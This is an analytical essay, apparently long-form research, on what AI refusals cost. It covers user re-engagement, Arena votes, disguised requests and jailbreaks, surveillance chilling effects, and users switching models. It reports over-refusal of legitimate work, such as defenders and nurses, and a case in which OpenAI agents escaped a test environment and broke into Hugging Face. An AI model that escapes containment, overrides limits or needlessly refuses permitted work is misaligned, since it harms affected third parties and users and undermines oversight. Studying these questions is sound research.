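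Kireyev calculates that, for four of the seven cells with significant losses, such a hidden cause would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched conversations before the matched result could be due to chance. A more direct check uses only pairs of nearly word-for-word identical prompts. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, the loss in these pairs is 11.7 points, close to the headline estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, it is 3.3 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with a headline estimate of 9.8. The evidence of a loss is therefore much firmer for the November version.

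Mistakes by the AI judge could also distort the results, since a response such as "I can't do that, but here is something close" is hard to classify. With the second judge, six of the seven significant losses remained significant. The exception was Vicuna-13b, whose estimated loss fell from 7.1 points to 1.8. These intervals don't account for repeat users, so they are somewhat too narrow. The refusal rate in the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo cell tripled within five months, from 8.4% to 25.4%, but adding the date to the analysis hardly changed the estimate.

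The method works poorly for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and nearly half of the prompts had a predicted refusal chance above 90%. Few similar prompts got an answer, so the estimated loss of 24.5 points is imprecise, with an interval from 12.9 to 36.1, and Kireyev leaves it out of the main results. Current safeguards may pose the same problem. If a separate classifier screens requests, as with Fable 5, identical prompts will usually get the same treatment, which leaves little random variation in refusals for the method to use. The people with the highest refusal rates, such as biologists and penetration testers, would be among the hardest to study this way.

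### Whose conversations these were

WildChat's users, who visited a research demo to try out chatbots, are not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among each service's least active users, creative writing made up 22% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. A novelist who is refused dialogue for a villain may react differently from someone who is refused information about a drug dose.

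Some of WildChat's users may have been programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later data of templated prompts, the sort a program sends to translate text or extract names from it, and they ended their analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of them. All of Kireyev's GPT-4.1-mini conversations date from 2025. The 20,690 in the risky sample came from only 1,017 IP addresses, about 20 each. If a program sends only one prompt per conversation, a refusal can't affect whether it continues. Such programs would explain why re-engagement was so low in this sample, and they would make the null result uninformative about people.

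The sample also provides little evidence of whether the refused requests were legitimate. The *Encanto* synopsis was probably harmless, but the same logs contain many jailbreak attempts, and the estimates combine the two. The cutoff on the risk score may also exclude some of the most valuable requests. A dry question about viral proteins or a software flaw could score close to zero on a tool built to detect abuse, sex and violence, and so be left out of the analysis.

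Finally, the models are old, ranging from GPT-4's first release in March 2023 to GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025. The estimated loss shrinks over the three dated GPT-4 versions, from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8, but the intervals overlap, and the versions had different users and covered different months. The trend can't safely be extended to the models of late 2026, some of which pass a flagged question to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

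### What silence means

A user who writes nothing further may have left satisfied. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed search sessions at Microsoft, including some with AI-written answers on the results page. The judges counted 53.2% of the searches that ended without a click as successful. The sample overrepresents difficult sessions, so the figure can't be generalized to all searches, but it shows that a user's silence is a poor sign of failure.

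Measuring whether users send another message can miss a real loss caused by a refusal. A nurse who asks a chatbot for a drug's toxic dose closes the window once she has the answer, but she may also close it if the chatbot refuses. She sends no further message in either case, so the estimated effect of the refusal is zero, even though it left her without the information she needed.

A follow-up message does not mean that the conversation is going well. *MonitrLLM* (2026) was a pilot study in which 25 students reported on 194 of their own chatbot conversations. The students said that 30% of the conversations with follow-up messages had failed, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. In Kireyev's data, most messages that users sent after a refusal were new attempts at the same request.

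The estimate is therefore a net figure. Suppose a model refuses 100 people, 30 of whom would have continued after an answer. Fifteen of those 30 give up, while 15 of the other 70, who would have left satisfied after an answer, write back to argue. The measured effect is zero, even though the refusal frustrated at least 30 people.

Users who leave a conversation may not have given up on their question. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo data, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once. One user of that model asked twice whether a more powerful AI would create a game modelling the Second World War, dropped the conversation in which the model refused, and continued the one in which it answered. Kireyev's measure counts the refused conversation as a departure, even if the user had only opened a new chat to try again. When Kireyev compared only conversations from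 different addresses, the estimated loss for this model grew. But a refused user who restarts still counts as having left in that comparison, so how much of the measured loss comes from restarts is unknown.

Other users go elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who used chatbots for mental-health support. One participant switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, saying that Gemini could "at least" offer some guidance. Another thought the chatbot was only trying to be safe, but was left feeling that nobody could help.

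### Votes against refusals

A second kind of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better response. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier separates two types of refusal that Kireyev's estimates combine: "ethical" refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, and "technical" ones, which cite a lack of ability or information.

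| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer. This comparison is in one respect cleaner than Kireyev's, because the same person sees both the refusal and the answer to the same prompt, so there is no need to find a similar user in the logs. It also provides more direct evidence about legitimate requests. OpenAI's moderation tool raised no flag on 70% of the prompts that received an ethical refusal, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of votes on these prompts and 11% on flagged ones, so most users did not vote for the refusal even when the tool had flagged the prompt.

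But a vote against a refusal on Arena doesn't show that the user would have left the conversation. Arena visitors see another model's answer on the same screen and can choose it without extra effort. ChatGPT users who get a refusal see no alternative, and have to reword their question or open another service to get one. They may dislike the refusal as much as Arena voters do and still carry on because they have other work to do in the same chat. Some Arena visitors are also there to test models. Someone who sends a provocative prompt to see which model will comply votes for the one that does, but the other model's refusal hasn't kept them from anything they needed.

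The Arena votes Pasch analyzed can't be used to estimate how many users left, because they record which response people preferred but not whether they kept talking. About 86% of Arena conversations ended after one prompt, and Pasch excluded the rest so that each vote would reflect a single pair of responses.

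## Do refusals teach users to disguise their requests?

Refusals lead some people to try again, and in two tests some models refused requests more often when the user explained the purpose. Legitimate users therefore have a reason to conceal it. But no published study appears to have tested whether refusals teach users to do this, by checking whether the same person words later requests differently after a refusal.

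A disguised request in a provider's log can reflect persistence, selection or learning. If the nurse who asked about a toxic dose is refused and immediately rewords her question, she is persisting, because she still wants that one answer. Another user may paste in a ready-made jailbreak before the model has refused him anything. Users like him are refused more often than others, so refusals and disguises appear together in the logs even if no refusal ever caused a disguise, an effect statisticians call selection. Learning occurs only if a refusal changes what someone does later on other subjects, for instance if the nurse asks about a different drug a month later and leaves out that she is treating a patient.

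### What people send next

Kireyev had an AI judge sort all 3,046 messages that followed a refusal in the 13 groups of conversations with usable estimates. The judge also sorted 2,000 messages that followed an answer.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retried, rephrased or refined the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalated, for example with a jailbreak | 19.5% | 6.5% |
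| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanked the model or made small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

These shares leave out empty messages, which made up 13% of the follow-ups after a refusal and 0.7% after an answer.

The 58% who retried include users who repeated their request word for word, clarified it honestly or rewrote it misleadingly, so a retry is not necessarily an attempt at disguise. Users revise their requests even more often after an answer than after a refusal, since asking for changes is a normal way to use a chatbot. Escalation is better evidence of disguise, although the judge also counted threats and other open pressure as escalation.

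The table covers only people who wrote again in the same conversation. They did so after about 14% of the 22,242 refusals in these groups, and escalation followed only about 2% of these refusals.

Escalation also makes up a larger share of follow-ups after a refusal partly because other users leave. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, about 27 of every 100 refused users would have written again after an answer, but only about 14 did after the refusal. If the escalation shares in the table applied to this model, about 1.8 of the 27 would have escalated after an answer, compared with 2.7 of the 14 after the refusal. The number of people escalating would rise by only half, even though their share of follow-ups would triple.

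Selection could explain some or all of that remaining increase. Kireyev drew the comparison messages from answered conversations in general, without matching their opening prompts to the refused ones. Models refuse jailbreaks more often than ordinary prompts, so the refused group probably contained more people who would have tried a jailbreak even without a refusal.

### Retries that counted as engagement

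Only GPT-3.5-turbo users seemed clearly more likely to write again after a refusal, though the margin of error was wide. Of those follow-ups, 41% were empty messages, which still counted as re-engagement, compared with 1.3% of follow-ups after an answer. An empty message made the model respond again, and when Kireyev spot-checked these conversations, the new response often contained what the model had just refused to provide.

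The matched comparisons also suggest persistence rather than disguise. In 455 of this model's 739 matched pairs, the two prompts were nearly identical, and many pairs came from a single internet address. When Kireyev matched refused prompts only with answered prompts from other addresses, the estimated gain fell from 7.0 points to 1.9, too small to distinguish from zero. A small number of people resending their own requests had produced most of the apparent gain. An empty message has no wording to disguise, and although these people may have learned that a refusal is partly a matter of luck, that is a reason to keep trying rather than to disguise a request.

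### Disguises that came first

People often retry a request in a new conversation, so looking only at the next message in the same chat misses many revisions. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, followed requests for stories across WildChat conversations. They linked prompts that shared much of their wording into 24,291 "edit trees", each starting from the earliest version of a request. For 94% of the prompts that revised an earlier one, the earlier version was in a different conversation.

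The study's strongest evidence on persistence compares what the same users did after refusals and after answers. On sensitive subjects, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the earlier text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. Because both figures come from the same people, the gap can't be merely the result of persistent users being refused more often. For the average user, about 36% of the repeats got past the refusal.

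Rewriting has a weaker connection to refusals. Among people who requested both explicit and non-explicit stories, the explicit trees were 1.78 times as large. Models refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others, but even among trees without refusals, the explicit ones were 1.54 times as large. These users kept rewriting largely because the stories interested them.

When a tree contained a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt 83% of the time, before the model could have refused any version of that story. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people typically start with jailbreaking rather than turn to it after a refusal.

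That conclusion holds for a single story, but the user may have adopted the jailbreak after having a different story refused the week before. The method of building trees could also inflate the 83%. If someone reacted to a refusal by rewriting the request from scratch, the disguised version would share too little wording with the earlier one to stay in its tree, so it would begin a new tree and count as an opening move.

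### Explanations that backfire

A user might try to avoid a refusal by explaining who she is and why she is asking. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested whether this helps, using 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest.

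Students may explain themselves most when a request looks suspicious, so the raw gap in refusal rates could reflect the tasks rather than the explanations. Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations but kept the technical content, and refusals fell to 13.7% on the same tasks. This suggests that the explanations accounted for most of the gap. They propose that training has made models more likely to refuse requests containing such claims because attackers often make them falsely, or that an explanation confirms that the subject is sensitive.

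The effect rests on few cases. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts, or around 140, contained such a statement, so the fall to 13.7% amounts to about 11 refusals. The study also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, including warnings about misuse. In a validation sample, this method labelled 50% of responses as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%. If explanations draw more warnings from a model that still helps, the method would exaggerate the effect of explanations. According to a summary by Scale Labs, one kind of context did help defenders, as models were somewhat more willing to assist them when an attack was already causing damage.

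An informal 2025 test, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, found a similar pattern on a harmless task. The tester asked four models to rewrite harmful queries as safe ones of the same length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial or poorer results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. All three runs used the same 100 items, so they show how consistent the models were on those items but not whether the result extends to other work. The test also tried only one phrase, and the inputs contained harmful text, which may have already made the models more likely to refuse.

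Candour can also make a refusal more likely when a request deserves one. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. Asking whether an act was acceptable, rather than telling the model to do it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%, which is desirable here. The models refused 85% of the most openly improper requests but only 33% of the most veiled ones. When asked directly, they recognised 91% of the veiled requests as misconduct, so failure to recognise misconduct explains little of the difference.

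These tests measured models, so they show that concealment can work but not that users notice. A defender who explains her purpose and gets a refusal can't tell whether the explanation caused it. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 200 requests with an explanation and 200 without to reliably detect a gap as large as the one between 21.8% and 11.6%. If users do learn to hide their purpose, they may learn it more from online advice, or from one retry that happened to work, than from carefully tracking their own results.

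### What honest users' silence would cost

The immediate loss from disguising a request is a worse answer. If a nurse says who she is and that her patient has kidney failure, a model can discuss monitoring and dose adjustment. If she mentions only a drug and a number, she may get a figure for healthy adults. Inventing a context is worse for the answer than leaving it out, because a reply written for a novel may favour drama over accuracy.

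The provider also loses information. Suppose that 900 legitimate and 100 harmful requests arrive about a security task, and half of each group include a claim of authorisation. Of the 500 requests with the claim, 50 are harmful. That is 10%, the same as for all requests, so the claim doesn't help identify the harmful ones. If two-thirds of the honest users who made the claim drop it after hearing that it causes refusals, while the attackers keep it, 50 of the remaining 200 claims, or 25%, come with harmful requests. A model trained on these requests could learn to treat the claim as a sign of harm, and the honest users who still made it would then be refused even more often. If attackers dropped the claim at the same rate, the harmful share would stay at 10%, but the provider would still have fewer examples of what legitimate work looks like.

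Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier relied on detailed descriptions of harmless uses, which are harder to write if harmless users hide what they do. Disguising a request can also make an innocent user look guilty, since a reviewer who finds a disguised question about malware can't easily tell whether a defender or an attacker wrote it. Losing some information about users' purposes might be tolerable, because anyone can lie about their purpose and a provider can check identity instead, but most users have no verified profession on file.

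### Evidence that would show learning

A test of learning would follow the same users before and after their first refusal and examine only their requests on new topics. It would compare them with similar users who got an answer at the same point. If the outcome is the share of requests in which users state their purpose,

effect of a refusal = (after − before, refused users) − (after − before, answered users)

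Suppose the share falls from 30% to 20% among refused users and from 30% to 26% among answered users. The answered users show how much wording would have changed anyway, so the refusal would account for 6 of the 10 percentage points. Looking only at new topics excludes repeated attempts at the refused request, and comparing users with their own earlier behaviour removes lasting differences between people who disguise requests and people who don't.

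The comparison with users whose requests were answered matters because people also drop explanations for ordinary reasons. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) describes one user who stopped writing "please" and "I need" over seven conversations and ended up typing only bare instructions. The study comes closest to the method required, because it follows 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations and separates how people ask from what they ask for. Regular users kept asking for new kinds of task, but within about five conversations most had settled into two to four ways of phrasing their requests.

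Zhu and colleagues studied users' habits rather than refusals, but their results suggest that any learning from refusals may happen early. A refusal in someone's second conversation might affect her later requests much more than one in her fiftieth. Habits can still change, since users began to vary their phrasing again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues also left out the background information that users supply in support of a request, which would probably include a nurse's remark about her patient. A study of concealment would have to measure that information.

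A rise in disguised requests over time wouldn't settle whether refusals teach users to disguise them, because the rise could come from new users who arrive with jailbreaks they found elsewhere. Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar effect in Copilot, where the average message grew more complex during 2024 mainly because new users wrote differently from earlier ones. Individual users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, about a third of the change in the whole population.

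Research on social media shows that users can learn to disguise what they write. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) cites studies in which users changed their vocabulary after moderators acted against them, in some cases to escape detection. But closing a whole community is a much larger event than refusing one prompt, and the community's members can work out together how to respond. The change in vocabulary may also be partly a selection effect. People who stayed on Reddit after a ban used less of their old group's language, perhaps because the most committed members had left.

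## Do people hold back questions they expect to be refused or recorded?

The best evidence that people hold back lawful questions, rather than just disguise them, comes from Wikipedia and Google traffic in 2013, after the public learned how much of their online activity the US government could see. Evidence about chatbots comes mostly from surveys and interviews, and nearly all of it concerns being recorded rather than being refused.

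### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed PRISM and other programmes that collected people's online communications. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether readers then avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism, which were still legal to read. Everyone heard the news at about the same time, so Penney had no unexposed group of readers and compared articles instead.

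The US Department of Homeland Security keeps a list of keywords for monitoring social media. Penney found 48 articles matching the keywords listed under "terrorism", such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". These articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint.

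His method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after, to avoid mistaking an existing trend for an effect:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the leaks + error

Here "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the monthly growth before the leaks, β₂ is the sudden change when they appeared, and β₃ is the change in monthly growth from then on.

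### Where the 20% and 30% figures come from

Some accounts of the study give a fall in views of about 20%, and others about 30%. The lower figure compares the articles' average monthly views, which were 2,775,709 before the leaks and 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney gives this as a 19.5% fall, although his numbers work out at 19.0%.

The higher figure, β₂, is an immediate loss of 995,085 views, or 34% of the total for May 2013. It is higher because traffic had been growing, so May was busier than the average month before the leaks. Views also recovered somewhat after the initial drop, which raised the later average.

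The page on Hamas inflated the higher figure. Wars in Gaza drove its views to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. The second surge came near the end of the series, so it tilted the later trend line upwards and lowered that line's starting point, which made the drop in June 2013 look larger. Without the Hamas page, the drop is 24%.

| Articles | Immediate drop, June 2013 | Statistically significant |
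|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| The same without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| 30 that raters found most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on security agencies and related subjects | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Removing the Hamas article also changes the long-run result. Monthly views of the other 47 articles had been growing by 41,421 each month, then began shrinking by 26,092 each month. With the Hamas article included, the trend did not change significantly. Penney's suggestion of a lasting chill therefore depends on excluding that article, though the wars are a good reason to exclude it.

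### What the comparison articles can rule out

Wikipedia was losing readers anyway, and the site-wide dip of 15% accounts for more than half of the 24% drop for terrorism articles, leaving about 9 points specific to terrorism. Traffic to infrastructure articles, such as "Bridge" and "Port authority", hardly changed, and neither did traffic to the most popular pages. The comparison with security articles is less clear. Their 19% drop shrank to 7% when Penney corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, while the drop for the most sensitive terrorism articles stayed at 25%. But he fitted a separate model to each group, and a significant drop in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ.

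The comparison groups do less to rule out the possibility that interest in the news had faded. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have waned by the summer even without the leaks. Articles about bridges would show no such decline. The leaks may also have sent curious readers to pages about security agencies, hiding a fall in that group's traffic.

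Penney did not pick the terrorism articles at random, but he used nearly the whole official list, which limited his freedom to choose articles that suited his hypothesis. A more serious problem is that a few busy pages dominate the total. The 30 most sensitive articles drew only about 30% of the views. Subtracting their views from the total for all 47 shows that the other 17, which raters found less sensitive, lost about 23% of their views, nearly as much as the sensitive ones. Readers who feared surveillance may have avoided the whole subject of terrorism, but fading news interest would produce the same pattern.

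*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out that Penney's counts cover only desktop computers, and that readers were gradually moving to phones. This could explain part of the long decline but not a sudden drop in one month. Page views also can't show whether the missing readers found the same material elsewhere, as some may have done even if fear of surveillance caused the entire fall.

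### Smaller effects on Google searches

Penney adapted his design from a study of Google searches by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker. They used the same government list, had raters score each search term's sensitivity, and compared sensitive terms with popular ones. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after June 2013.

The statistician Lumley (2014), in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, discussed an early version of their study. Searches that might interest the government had decreased slightly in the United States but not in other countries, while searching in general kept growing. A worldwide change in search habits is therefore unlikely to explain the decrease. But Lumley noticed a similar fall in other private searches, including ones that might embarrass someone in front of a friend. He wrote that either something other than fear of the government was affecting searches, or people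 also worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography.

Searches fell but returned to their normal pace after a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Tucker and Marthews still conclude in their 2017 chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, that mass surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect. The evidence better supports a modest effect in the first months than a permanent one.

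In March 2012, Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services, which is a closer parallel to a chatbot company storing conversations. *Anonymity, Autonomy, and the Collection of Personal Data* compares sensitive searches with popular harmless ones and finds only a small, short-lived fall in the sensitive ones. The fall was no larger in states where people seemed to care more about privacy. One proposed explanation is that typing an embarrassing question into Google still felt more private than asking another person.

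### Being watched and being refused

Surveillance threatens people with suspicion or punishment, while a refusal usually costs them a minute. Suppose an answer would save a nurse *v* minutes, asking takes *c* minutes, and the chatbot refuses such questions with probability *r*. If asking also carries a chance *q* of a serious consequence that would cost her *L* minutes, asking is worthwhile only if

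(1 − r)v > c + qL

Suppose an answer would save a user 10 minutes, asking takes one minute, and the chance of refusal is 80%. If refusal is the only risk, she should still ask, because she can expect to save two minutes by spending one. If asking also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing her account and, with it, a 40-hour week of work, the expected loss rises by 2.4 minutes and asking is no longer worthwhile. If people reason roughly like this, the prospect of refusal will deter mainly those who are almost certain to be refused or have little to gain from an answer. A small risk of something worse, such as losing an account, could deter many more.

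Such threats exist. Providers can suspend accounts, and OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it may refer a conversation to the police if its reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A refusal may make the nurse more aware of these possibilities, since she learns from it that her question set off some kind of check.

A risk deters only people who know or suspect that it exists. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that courts or the police can subpoena chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo promotes its own private chatbot service, so it has an interest in such findings. If the figure is roughly right, few people can be holding back because of subpoenas in particular, although some may vaguely suspect that somebody is watching. A widely reported prosecution based on chat logs could quickly make more people aware of the risk,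 as the Snowden leaks did for government surveillance.

Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) reports a March 2014 survey that asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react to hypothetical situations. Of these, 78% said they would be more careful about what they searched for if the government were monitoring them, and 65% said so if an internet company were. Learning that a friend had received a legal warning about downloading had almost as much effect as government monitoring, at 77%. By analogy, posts about suspended accounts or absurd refusals could deter people who have never experienced either.

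### What chatbot users and non-users report

Many people who avoid chatbots mention privacy. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 51% of whom never used one. Of these non-users, 54% said a major reason was concern about the use of their personal information, which is more than a quarter of all adults. Only 3% said a major reason was fear of other people's judgement. But 60% said a major reason was lack of interest, and respondents could choose several reasons, so better privacy might win over few of them. Refusals were not among the five reasons the survey offered.

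*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who used AI for questions about sexual and reproductive health. Nine participants worried about government access to their conversations, including those about abortion. One imagined the authorities noticing that "this person is in Texas and they're looking up this information". These women used AI despite their worries, and the study would probably have missed women who were too afraid to ask at all.

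Others ask but reveal less. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental-health support. Several removed identifying details but kept what they considered essential, and one kept her prompts "super anonymous" so that the chatbot could not build a "dossier" on her. Seven acknowledged possible harm but said immediate relief mattered more. Cost also often outweighed privacy, since someone who can't afford a therapist may have no alternative that is more private.

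There is also evidence that chatbots draw out questions people would otherwise keep to themselves. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. One respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) was more open with AI than with people, for fear of being judged. But someone may confide in a chatbot about her marriage and still avoid asking it about abortion, so a general measure of openness can miss reluctance to ask about particular subjects.

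None of these surveys and interviews tracks what people asked before and after they learned about stored chats, human review or referrals to the police. They also don't isolate the effect of expecting a refusal, so the share of legitimate questions that go unasked for that reason could be negligible or substantial.

### Test questions withheld from Fable 5

The clearest case of people withholding prompts because of a recording rule involves professional testers. When Claude Fable 5 launched, users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their proprietary test questions for this reason. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

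That condition indicates what the same organisation would have done under a different retention rule, which the interviews could not show. However, the foundation's motive was unusual. It had no reason to fear punishment and was protecting a secret test that would lose its value if the questions leaked. A law firm with confidential files has a similar reason to hold back, but this motive doesn't apply to a teenager with an embarrassing symptom.

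### Why surveys mislead, and two ways to improve them

In response to similar surveillance, 78% of Penney's respondents expected to be more careful, while Google searches fell by 5%. These figures are compatible because the survey didn't measure how much less people would search. If 78% of people each dropped about one sensitive search in 16, the total would fall by 5%. People also predict their own behaviour poorly, and it is easy to say one would be "more careful".

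The wording and subject of a survey question can shift answers in either direction. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* describes a survey by the chatbot vendor ChatOn in which more than half of respondents said they avoided sharing sensitive personal details. Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* reports that 52% of respondents had told an AI something they would not tell a human, and 66% said privacy concerns would not make them use AI less. People who already distrust AI may also cite privacy as the reason for a choice they would have made anyway.

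A vignette experiment reduces the influence of general distrust on people's answers. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 very short stories about what happened to chatbot data, with seven factors varied at random. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reproduces a vignette of this kind, in which a large US technology company receives all of a user's conversations, with identifying information left in, to fight terrorism. The user rates whether this is appropriate. Someone who distrusts every AI company will rate every version of the story low, but this effect largely cancels out when researchers compare the versions.

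Of the 300 users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. They rated how appropriate and how worrying each use of data was, but someone who finds a use worrying may still ask their question. To measure a chilling effect, researchers could describe a question, randomly vary the chance of refusal, how long the company keeps the chat, and whether it might contact the police, then ask participants if they would send the question. Participants would still be predicting their own behavior, but the experiment would separate the fear of refusal from the fear of being recorded.

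A list experiment can estimate how many people have done something they don't want to admit. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 chatbot users into two equal groups. One group sees four ordinary statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a trip", and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I have decided not to ask a chatbot something because it might be recorded". If the averages are 2.10 and 2.28, the difference suggests that about 18% have held back a question for that reason, although nobody has revealed their own answer.

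This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points either way, compared with less than 2 if all 2,000 people were asked directly. A list experiment also can't correct for faulty memory, or for missing people who decline surveys because they are so wary of being recorded.

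## Do refused users move to models with fewer safeguards?

Some refused users do move to models with fewer safeguards, but no published study shows how many. Kireyev's estimates don't cover what users do after the conversation ends. The best-documented case is a company investigating a break-in. American firms also sent far more of their AI work to Chinese models in 2026, apparently mainly because of price, and anyone can download a model with its safeguards removed. The available data don't link either the shift to Chinese models or such downloads to refusals.

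### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had reduced their refusals of hacking requests and switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of the test environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

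Hugging Face's staff shut the intruder out on 13 July without knowing whose it was. They had logs of more than 17,000 actions, too many to read by hand, so they wanted an AI model to reconstruct what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the team first sent the logs to leading models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, the company wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

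The disclosure didn't name the models. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) attributes the same names to Hugging Face's technical report of 27 July. Fable's fallback is an Opus model, so it probably wouldn't have helped.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The attacker had split its messages into pieces and encrypted them. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and staff used GLM-5.2 to work out the scheme and decode the rest. The finished timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face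 estimates that AI cut the analysis from days to hours.

News coverage gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, says the company used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) says the model brought the agent under control. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic work. The known harm from the refusals is therefore a delay to the investigation, and the company hasn't said how long the delay was.

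Hugging Face said another benefit of running the model in-house was that the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, never left the company's systems. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. But it added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", a caveat that some people left out when they cited the case in policy debates.

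On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack and announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity or profession the company has checked. When reporters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to that announcement and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne. If the later accounts are right about which models refused, OpenAI loosened safeguards for a customer whose requests Anthropic's models had refused.

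This case links a refusal to a switch more clearly than any set of chatbot logs does, because the same team tried the hosted models, was refused, and took the same files to another model within days. A similar case in the future would be weaker evidence, because Hugging Face now has a privacy reason to start with its own model whether or not a hosted one would answer.

Few refused users resemble Hugging Face, though. It employs specialists in running open models and had the hardware for a large one. It also had an interest in telling the story, since its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has built the business on open-source AI and has long opposed restrictions on it, as Forlini notes. A hospital's IT department with the same logs might have given up or read a sample by hand, and would then have had no success to report. Public accounts therefore probably overrepresent the people for whom switching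 worked. One case also isn't enough to estimate a diversion ratio, which depends on what all the refused users did.

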